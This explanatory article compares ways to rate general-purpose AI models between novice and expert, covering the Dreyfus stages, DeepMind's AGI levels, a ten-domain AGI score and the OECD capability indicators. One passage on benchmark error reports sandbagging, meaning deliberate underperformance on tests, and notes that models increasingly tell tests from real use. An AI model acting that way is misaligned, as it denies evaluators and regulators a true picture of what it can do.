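# Placing general-purpose AI models between novice and expert: the measuring methods open to regulators

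## What it means to call a model a novice or an expert

General-purpose AI models are the large, adaptable programs behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers, researchers and lawmakers often compare a model's abilities to those of a novice, a competent worker or an expert, or say that it outperforms every human. Some laws and company safety policies now attach duties to such descriptions, so what was a loose comparison now has to be measured. No method has solved this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found no widely accepted taxonomy of AI capabilities and warned that uneven performance makes any single metric hard to use.

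### Models, capabilities and scores

Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, unlike narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Generality is the breadth of tasks over which a model reaches a given level, and is therefore separate from the level itself. For example, a chess program can beat every living player and still have almost no generality.

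General-purpose models can do many different tasks because of how they are trained. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers hide words in a text and train a language model to fill them in. To do this for arbitrary text, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks that nobody trained it to do. A model is only one part of the system people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters.

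A capability is what a model can do, and how well, when someone has set it up and prompted it properly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is evidence about the capability, but it can be too high or too low. It is too high when the benchmark's questions were in the training data and the model recalls the answers, a problem that most developers neither track nor disclose. The score can also be too high because the test leaves out part of the job. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it.

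A model scores below its ability when elicitation is poor, meaning that the tester chooses the wrong prompts, withholds useful tools or allows too little computing time. For example, the same model can do markedly better on competition mathematics if it has longer to work before answering. The harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory during a test, can affect scores in a similar way. The developer or the model may also deliberately lower the score, which is called sandbagging, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did. Easy benchmarks have a different problem, called saturation, in which the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them.

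These errors differ for a regulator because a success under fair conditions shows that a model can do something, while a failure may only show that the tester did not find the right set-up. This is why Bengio and colleagues consider it so difficult to prove that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

### Where the words come from

A well-known ordering of skill levels comes from Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley. The United States Air Force funded the research. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) drew on pilot interviews, flight manuals and studies of chess players, and named five stages: novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) gave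 a revised list of novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert.

Chess shows what they meant. A novice adds up fixed values for the pieces and trades whenever the total is favourable. An advanced beginner has seen enough games to recognise a weakened king's side. A competent player picks a plan and ignores whatever is irrelevant to it. A proficient player sees at once what matters but still has to calculate what to do about it. An expert sees the move immediately. In one demonstration, the brothers had an international master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which they took as a sign that he was hardly calculating.

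The stages describe how a person perceives a situation and decides what to do, and only indirectly how good the results are. They come in a fixed order. The 1980 scheme lists four mental functions, each with a primitive and a sophisticated form, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus hold that a person attains the sophisticated form of each function only after attaining it in all the earlier ones. These four changes, made in sequence, produce five stages. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) makes the slightly weaker claim that learning "usually" proceeds this way.

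A language model learns from text by beginners and masters together, so its training does not impose that order of rules first and experience later. In the brothers' scheme, even a novice monitors his own performance. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models often lack this self-monitoring and gives a chess endgame as an example. A model may thus have an expert's store of chess positions but lack a beginner's habit of checking. An employer can assume that an experienced accountant knows how to add, but it is unsafe to infer a model's basic skills from its advanced ones. For a model, the word "expert" can therefore refer only to results that someone has measured.

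### Four measurable meanings

There are four common ways to turn "novice" and "expert" into numbers, and they can give different results for the same model. Suppose a regulator wants to know how good a model, M, is at bookkeeping.

The regulator could rank M among people by giving M and a group of people the same fifty questions. The people's results form the human baseline. M answers forty correctly, which is a better score than 97 of 100 adults picked at random get, but better than only 45 of 100 working accountants. M's rank therefore depends on the reference population, the group against whom the regulator ranks it.

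Alternatively, the regulator could grade the tasks and leave human performance out of the calculation. Raters give each short task a demand level for the skill it requires, from 1 (copying a figure into the right column) to 5 (untangling the accounts of two merged companies). M gets nearly everything right at levels 1 and 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 10% at level 5. Its ability level, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, is 4.

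The regulator can also measure M against human working time. It records how long each job takes a skilled bookkeeper and finds the job length at which M succeeds at a stated rate. This length is M's time horizon. The regulator can also use the years of experience an employer would ask for instead of working time. If M has a 2% risk of making a mistake it never repairs for every minute of human work in a job, its chance of finishing a job of *n* minutes is 0.98 to the power *n*. That is about 80% at 11 minutes, 50% at 34 minutes and under 1% at four hours.

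Finally, the regulator could measure uplift, which is how much people's work improves when they have M compared with the resources they would otherwise use, rather than what M does alone. Of 100 beginners with manuals and a search engine, 20 produce correct year-end accounts, compared with 50 of another 100 who also have M. Among practising accountants, 80 of 100 do so with or without M.

| What the regulator measures | M's result | The word it suggests |
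|---|---|---|
| Rank among all adults | Above 97 of 100 | Expert |
| Rank among accountants | Above 45 of 100 | Competent |
| Difficulty of short tasks | Ability level 4 of 5 | Expert, if level 4 means specialist work |
| Human working time | 34 minutes at 50% success | Novice, fit for a trainee's jobs |
| Help to beginners | From 20 to 50 successes in 100 | A useful adviser |
| Help to accountants | No change | No advance on an expert |

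The numbers are consistent, because a hard task may be short and a long one may consist of easy steps, any of which can go wrong. People also do better on long tasks than a constant risk of error would predict. *Cognitive Dark Matter* attributes this to metacognition, the habit of monitoring and correcting one's own work, which lets a person recover from accumulating errors even if a machine is better at each step. Tests made of short questions barely measure this ability.

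Real measurements also diverge. For software tasks, Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of late 2025 succeeded 50% of the time on jobs of just over two hours, but reached 80% only on jobs of 25 minutes. The choice of success rate therefore changes the horizon about fivefold. On uplift, they cite one study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people worked with it, and another in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, though they believed they were working faster.

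### Uneven capability

So far M has had one score per test, which doesn't show where its mistakes fall. Its forty correct answers might include every question on domestic accounts and none of the ten on foreign currency, while an accountant who also scores forty may well have mistakes scattered across both topics. The two have the same rank, but only the accountant could safely work for a firm that trades abroad.

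Researchers use the word "jagged" for this pattern of expert performance on some tasks and failure on others that people find easy. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that the economist Gans credits the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, give several examples. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. At the time, leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

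Weaknesses of this sort may disappear with the next release, so a rule should not depend on any of them. The comparison with people can also reverse within a single benchmark, depending on how much time both are given. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a literature review, cites a result from the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32. The review also finds that the human advantage on long work has been shrinking.

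An average hides this variation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that a user's gains depend on whether she can identify the tasks on which the model is reliable and avoid using it for the others. This is difficult because the two kinds of task may look alike. In a field experiment with management consultants, AI improved work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. A single label for the whole model doesn't help her tell them apart, and "expert" may mislead her, because she could rightly assume that a human expert had mastered the basics.

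It does not yet seem possible to predict a model's gaps instead of testing for them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* traces some failures to their source, but in a small artificial task whose two layers the researchers had designed. A network that learned the upper layer learned the lower one only in part, which accounted for some of its mistakes. In a large model, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires, let alone whether the model carries them out.

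### Why regulators want a placement

Despite these difficulties, a regulator would find it hard to do without the scale, because it has to decide which models its rules cover and which safeguards a covered model needs. The EU's AI Act makes the first decision with a definition based on "significant generality" and competent performance of many distinct tasks. It adds further duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. For the second decision, companies write if-then commitments, which require the developer to apply a stated protection if a model reaches a stated capability. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of safety measures in 2025, and several added safeguards to new models that year because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.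 Judging a model by how much it helps novices places it on the scale in the uplift sense.

Wang and colleagues object to the whole approach and would regulate uses and impacts instead. They argue that a model that writes children's stories, drafts contracts and screens job applicants raises different concerns in each role, and that a rule for the model itself must leave out the details that create the risk. Such a rule has to rely on technical properties, such as size or computing power, which are easy to measure but are poor indicators of harm. Capability tests do not solve this problem, in their view, because benchmark tasks often bear little resemblance to the work that people give to models. The argument has force for ordinary commercial uses, where a sector's own regulator can see the harm. It is weaker where the harm would be catastrophic, because a regulator can test for a capability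 before release but can enforce a rule about use only after somebody has broken it.

That point about timing comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026), a working paper on how governments draft such rules. The sample includes the EU, Korea, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, but not the United States or China. The 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills examined contain 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a closely related term. Just over two thirds of the definitions do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, and instead convey breadth by listing kinds of content, such as text or images. Eighteen cover only generative AI and define it by what it produces. Under definitions like these, a weak image generator and a model that outperforms professional chemists may fall into the same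 class.

Only the EU and Korea add what Schwab and colleagues code as a capability trigger, a category that covers any quantitative threshold, including training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model). Precision is also rarest in the binding instruments, where it would matter most. Fifteen of the twenty impose obligations without defining the class of models at all. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions do not represent the world as a whole. They also built their criteria partly from the EU's Act, which helps to explain why the EU meets all of them. Including definitions of generative AI could have inflated the emphasis on outputs, but the broader pattern held when they removed the twelve instruments that relied only on such definitions.

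Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 13 forbid an outcome and 24 forbid a capability. Only about a fifth of those 24 are binding. None of the 127 includes a threshold for how capable a model must be before the prohibition takes effect.

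## Google DeepMind's levels: ranking a model among people

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a scale that could supply such a threshold. In *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rank a system among people and name each range of ranks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. After reviewing nine definitions of AGI, they concluded that a series of levels would be more useful than a single endpoint. Engineers similarly grade self-driving cars by how much of the driving the car does.

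### The levels

The scale has two dimensions, generality and performance. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Morris and colleagues chose the examples below, nearly all of which date from 2023 or earlier.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems (one task or a clearly defined set) | General systems (a wide range of non-physical tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
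| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
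| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 of every 100 people in the group. The first version of the paper called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and some later papers still use that name. The levels describe what a system achieves, not how it does so, which avoids the problem with the Dreyfus stages. They cover what a system can do under test, whether or not anyone has put it to use. The paper has a separate scale for how independently a system acts.

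For the Competent level and above, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, such as literate, fluent speakers for English writing. For the Emerging level, it is unskilled people. A model that drafts contracts better than a layperson but worse than two thirds of lawyers is therefore Emerging at that task, although a client might find it quite useful.

It is not always clear who counts as having a skill. If one fluent adult in a hundred writes for a living, a model can reach the 90th percentile of fluent adults without matching any professional writer. Everyone who performs surgery is a professional, so the 90th percentile of surgeons is a far higher standard. "Expert" would be a lower standard for writing than for surgery unless the regulator fixed the comparison group for each task in advance.

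Morris and colleagues apply their own rule loosely to DALL-E 2. They rate it Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with people in general rather than with people who have learned to draw. They also suspect that it is only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that bring out its best work. A rating therefore depends on how the model is prompted as well as on which people it is compared with.

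A percentile also doesn't show how large the gaps between scores are. Suppose 100 bookkeepers take a test of fifty questions. 45 of them score 47, another 45 score 48, and ten score 49 or 50. A model that scores 47 beats nobody, one that scores 48 beats 45 people, and one that scores 49 beats 90 and counts as Expert. Two more correct answers would move a model from the bottom of the group to the top tenth. On a task where people's scores vary widely, the same rise in percentile could require a much larger improvement.

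The top level has a further difficulty, because testing a sample of people cannot show that a system outperforms everyone. AlphaFold is a fairly clear case, since it predicts protein shapes better than the world's leading scientists. But Morris and colleagues expect superhuman general systems to have skills that people lack, such as communicating with animals, and there would be no human results to rank those skills against.

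### From ten results to one rating

To earn a general rating at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. It can be better or worse on the others. Suppose a model has the following percentiles, each measured among adults who have the skill.

| Task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Solving a mathematics problem | 99 |
| Translating a letter | 96 |
| Writing a short essay | 93 |
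| Summarising a report | 92 |
| Writing simple code | 91 |
| Answering medical questions | 90 |
| Planning a journey | 62 |
| Reading a chart | 55 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it | 35 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 |

The model is at or above the 90th percentile on six tasks and the 50th on eight. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, Competent if it means at least 80%, and only Emerging if it means at least 90%. The rule doesn't use the model's average percentile, which is about 73.

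Morris and colleagues do not settle which of these readings is right. They require the level on "most" tasks in one place and accept a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark in another. Yet they also expect the necessary share to be very high, though probably short of 100%. They leave the exact figure to later research and do not decide whether some tasks should be compulsory. They describe the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, and if it were compulsory, the model in the example would be rated Emerging however well it did on other tasks.

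The rating depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the cut-off. If five more tasks were added and the model ranked at the 70th percentile on each, it would be at Expert level on only six of fifteen. It would no longer have a majority and would drop to Competent, even though the model itself had not changed. A developer who helped to choose the tasks could raise the model's rating by including more tasks that it does well.

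Morris and colleagues had no such set of tasks when they rated the leading chatbots in September 2023. They judged ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those that depend on factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall. These ratings are now only of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced all three.

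The researchers called their placements approximate and said that only a standardised benchmark could make them unambiguous. They did not propose one, because they thought the work was too complex and needed people from many organisations and disciplines. They described what it should contain: realistic and open-ended tasks, tests of whether a system can identify its own limits, and a procedure for adding new tasks. Testers could refute a rating by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. They could confirm a rating only if the system kept passing as they added tasks.

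Morris and colleagues also link the levels to risks. They expect widespread job losses at Expert AGI and most of the extreme risks at the two levels above it. Below Expert, they attribute most risks to what people do with the system. However, an overall rating is a poor warning of misuse, because an Emerging AGI may already be an expert at one dangerous task. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that masters chemical engineering before it learns to reason about ethics. They recommend that developers publish each model's levels across different tasks, which would help a regulator more than the overall label.

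### Degrees of generality

The table has only two columns for breadth, so a chess program and a voice assistant both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general it is. They propose five degrees of generality above zero and apply them to four systems.

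| Degree | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1: Single speciality | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
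| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Most domains of human cognitive work | None of the four |
| G.5: Fully general | Every human cognitive task | None of the four |

Their objection applies more to the table than to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but their table divides that range in two. The finer scale improves on this at the lower end, where it separates a system that plays one game from a self-driving car that has to combine navigation, steering and obeying traffic law.

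The scale is less helpful for general-purpose models. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher on all three of their other scales: autonomy, effect on the environment and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to just under half of them, so it would group together many models that a regulator might want to compare. The scale also uses the terms "mastery" and "successful" operation without defining how good a system has to be.

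A regulator could show both depth and breadth by reporting the share of tasks on which a model reaches each level. The model in the example is at Expert level or above on 60% of its tasks and at Competent level or above on 80%. The regulator would then not have to decide what "most" means.

### The 2026 framework: ten abilities and a sample of the public

Google DeepMind returned to the missing benchmark in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose authors include three of the 2023 team, set out a procedure for testing a system. They divide cognition into ten faculties, drawing on psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic:

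- perception, or taking in information from the senses
- generation, or producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and they should be held out, or kept private, so that no developer can train a model on them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large group of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentiles, one for each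 faculty, make up the system's cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that result. They no longer ask whether a system reaches a level on most tasks, because one faculty below the median puts it in the first group. The model in the earlier example might well belong there, given its trouble with learning a game and knowing when to ask for help.

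The human sample has changed too. It should now match the adult population demographically, except that everyone in it must have finished upper secondary school or the equivalent. This matters little for an ability that everyone uses, such as attention, but it greatly changes what a percentile means for a specialised skill. If people with the skill make up a share *q* of the sample and all of them do better than everyone without it, a model at percentile *p* among the skilled people is at percentile 100(1 − *q*) + *qp* in the whole sample.

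| Model's percentile among skilled adults | In the sample, if everyone has the skill | If one person in five has it | If one in fifty has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10 | 82 | 98.2 |
| 50th (Competent in 2023) | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| 90th (Expert in 2023) | 90 | 98 | 99.8 |

A model rated Competent by the 2023 standard thus appears at the 99th percentile on the new scale if one person in 50 has the skill. If only one in 200 has it, a model can reach the 99th percentile without outperforming any of them. The top of the new scale therefore separates competent professionals from experts poorly, and many safety rules need that distinction.

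The change makes sense for basic faculties such as attention and memory. Nobody can pick out the adults who "have" these skills, so the whole population is the natural comparison. But the full list of abilities also includes legal, financial and medical knowledge, which is classed under memory, and problem-solving in particular fields. For these, a regulator would need a second sample made up of specialists.

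Under the new framework, evaluators test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues argue that developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and that a bare model would behave differently from the product people use. They acknowledge the drawback that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test of memory, since a system can search the internet for historical events instead of recalling them.

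Each percentile needs a margin of error, because the tasks may be few or badly worded, they may not isolate the faculty being tested, and the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task. Combining all the tasks for a faculty into one score also hides uneven performance within it. A system that reads text very well but miscounts the objects in a picture could still score above the median on perception.

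The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and it does not score any real model. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate, partly because many are public and they barely cover metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind is working with academic researchers on private tests to fill these gaps. The paper says researchers still have to establish how well the ten faculties predict performance at real work.

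### A score out of 100

A rival scheme, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), does score real models, and it also divides cognition into ten domains. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a model that scored 100 would count as AGI.

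| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

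Each domain is divided into smaller abilities, each with its own points. Storage, for example, gives 4 points for linking new pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A typical task is to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. Neither model earned any storage points. In retrieval, both models earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and names fluently, but none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts.

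GPT-5's 57% reflects the tasks it can do, not the share of adults it outperforms. A grader awards the points by hand, using whatever tests seem best at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. They also say that 100% stands for someone who has mastered every dimension, which is more than having a college degree. An actual graduate might well score lower.

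Reviewers disagree about how well human results support the scheme. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, rates the scheme highly for naming its reference population and relying on tests with population norms. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their criticism seems fair, because a norm for a human test doesn't by itself show how people would do on tasks adapted for a machine.

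The two teams also treat tools differently. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a search engine that makes up for unreliable recall is a "contortion" that hides a weakness, and so is a very long prompt that stands in for lasting memory. Burnell and colleagues would normally test the system with its built-in tools. The same product could therefore look much weaker under the first scheme than under the second.

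Equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and other weights give very different scores. If only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 97% and GPT-4 60%. Under a milder change, with each domain counting for 5% to 15% of the total, GPT-5's score ranges from 43.5% to 70.5% and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%. GPT-5 would therefore meet a legal threshold of 50% or 60% under some reasonable weights and fall short under others. It would never rank below GPT-4, however, because it does at least as well in every domain.

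The weights within domains are just as debatable. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point, the same as planning. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a standard list of 16 broad human abilities and finds that six are missing. Most of these are physical or sensory, such as touch and smell, but one is domain-specific knowledge, which is much of what separates a specialist from other educated adults. Hendrycks and colleagues say they deliberately excluded specialised, economically valuable know-how. Their score can therefore measure how far a model is from an all-round educated adult, but it provides very little evidence of whether the model is an expert at anything.

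Another problem with adding up the points is that strength in one domain can make up for complete failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for every domain. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to make the overall score reflect such weaknesses. The method raises each domain score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*th root. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains lower the result more, and at *p* = −1 a single domain near zero brings the whole score close to zero. Fourati then averages over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the total in the published table) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

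Fourati notes that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. The agreement proves little, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. The new score also depends on how the formula handles zeros. At *p* = 0 the formula multiplies the domain scores together, so GPT-5's zero for storage would make the result zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one in a million, which gives 16% at *p* = 0. Replacing them with one in a thousand would give about 31% and raise the overall score from 24% to about 29%, although no tester could detect the difference in the model.

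Such a score can change abruptly. In one of Fourati's simulations, GPT-5's storage result rises from 0 to 3 points out of 10 and everything else stays the same. The ordinary average goes from 58% to 61%, but the formula's overall score more than doubles, to about 55%. A regulator that wanted to rule out severe weaknesses could do so more openly by setting a minimum for each domain.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, cites those scores, 27% and 57%, as evidence that "current systems" have highly uneven profiles, although the newer model dates from 2025.

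## The OECD's indicators: placing AI by expert judgement

In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, mainly to help governments plan for changes in work and education. The indicators describe what AI can do at five levels of each of nine human abilities. Experts decide which description fits the best current systems, without ranking those systems against a sample of people.

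### Nine scales with five levels

Six of the scales cover mental and social abilities: language; problem solving; creativity; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and memory, learning and knowledge. The other three cover vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence (acting independently in physical surroundings). On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers all aspects of the human ability. Levels 2 to 4 mark the major steps between them.

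Work on the indicators took five years. An early chapter, Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposed 14 abilities and reviewed the difficulties of giving human tests to AI. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists later developed the nine scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the group chose abilities over jobs or tasks because a list of tasks would not show clearly where AI had advanced. A modern economy has tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, and most of them need several abilities at once.

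The OECD describes the language levels as follows, here in shortened form.

| Level | Use of language | Knowledge and reasoning | How the system learns | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords, in text and in one language | None | People write its rules | Keyword web search |
| 2 | Produces grammatical language in two forms, such as text and speech, in the best-documented languages | Draws on one collection of texts; basic problem solving | Developers retrain it and may have to redesign it | Working out a sentence's grammar |
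| 3 | Reliably gets the meaning right, in most forms and a variety of languages | Draws on several collections; some logic and social reasoning | Developers fine-tune it, which means training it further for particular purposes | Scoring essays |
| 4 | Interprets context, in all forms and many languages, including some with few written sources | Draws on knowledge on the scale of the web; analyses complex subjects | It learns continuously, so new versions need no major redesign | Dialogue |
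| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, and picks up any language from a few examples | Combines up-to-the-minute knowledge with critical thinking | It keeps learning throughout its life | Describing a video |

The problem-solving levels depend mostly on how much of the problem someone has already defined for the system.

- **Level 1:** The system receives a full specification of the vans, addresses and time limits, and finds a schedule.
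- **Level 2:** The problem arrives in the standard terms of the field. The system combines the figures with reasoning about how the situation will change, such as how traffic builds up during the morning.
- **Level 3:** The baker explains the problem in everyday words, and the system turns the explanation into something it can solve. This level also includes reasoning about what people think and intend.
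- **Level 4:** Nobody states the problem. The system works out from customers' complaints and drivers' behaviour what has gone wrong, and develops an approach.
- **Level 5:** The late deliveries are bound up with a staff dispute and a change in food-safety law. The system has to draw on several fields and deal with the people involved.

The OECD ordered these levels by how difficult they are for AI, which is often very different from how difficult they are for people, so the levels do not run from novice to expert. Most adults can unload a dishwasher, a level 4 manipulation task, and help someone to dress, which is level 5. Yet programs at level 2 in problem solving already plan logistics better than any human.

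The human standard also varies from scale to scale. Level 5 in vision means ordinary human sight. In creativity, the general population is at level 4, and level 5 means work as good as that of world-class artists and inventors. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. A model at level 3 on two scales may therefore be much closer to ordinary human ability on one than on the other, and an average of its levels on all nine scales would have no clear meaning.

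### The ratings

AI reaches a level only when systems can accurately and consistently do what the level's description requires. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the state of the art as of November 2024. Its commentary and the OECD's article *From PISA to AI* also show how large language models did on most of the scales.

| Scale | Published level | Systems that earned it | Language models alone |
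|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o and similar models | 3, only just |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and logic programs | 1 |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017 | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | 3 |
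| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | No separate rating |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | Not applicable |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Not applicable |

Every published rating is 2 or 3. The OECD attributes this pattern to the way it built the scales, so it doesn't necessarily mean that AI is about halfway to human ability in everything. The experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what was still difficult for it at the upper ones, so the best systems were always likely to land near the middle.

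No single system received all nine ratings. The level 2 rating for problem solving describes programs that work through formally stated goals and constraints. Language models can take problems stated in everyday words, which is a level 3 skill, but the experts judged them unreliable and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve. The experts judged the preview of o1, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, the same way. A regulator who read the published table as a description of ChatGPT would therefore have overrated it on both problem solving and creativity.

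### From test results to a rating

Where tests existed, the experts matched each test's tasks to the level descriptions and looked for the highest level at which AI performed robustly. For language, they sampled half of the roughly 40 task types that researchers use to organise the field and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. They had no formula for converting a score into a level. The level that a test's tasks matched could also change, because researchers make some of these tests harder as AI improves.

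The vision team had the most systematic evidence. It rated a sample of 120 of the more than 600 known applications. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. The team also rated 32 component skills, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT-4o. It chose level 3 as the highest level with robust performance, although the typical application was at level 2. ChatGPT-4o's answers seem to be weak evidence of how good AI is at vision, but the sample of applications pointed to the same level.

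For metacognition, Hernández-Orallo and a colleague came closer to a measurement. They defined each level by what a task demands, without mentioning people or AI. They then took three existing tests of whether a system can tell what information it needs, whether a fact is knowable and how to weigh conflicting evidence. They estimated the demand of each question and compared the models' results with those estimates. Someone else could repeat most of these steps, but the detailed chapter puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", while the overview puts the most advanced language models at level 2.

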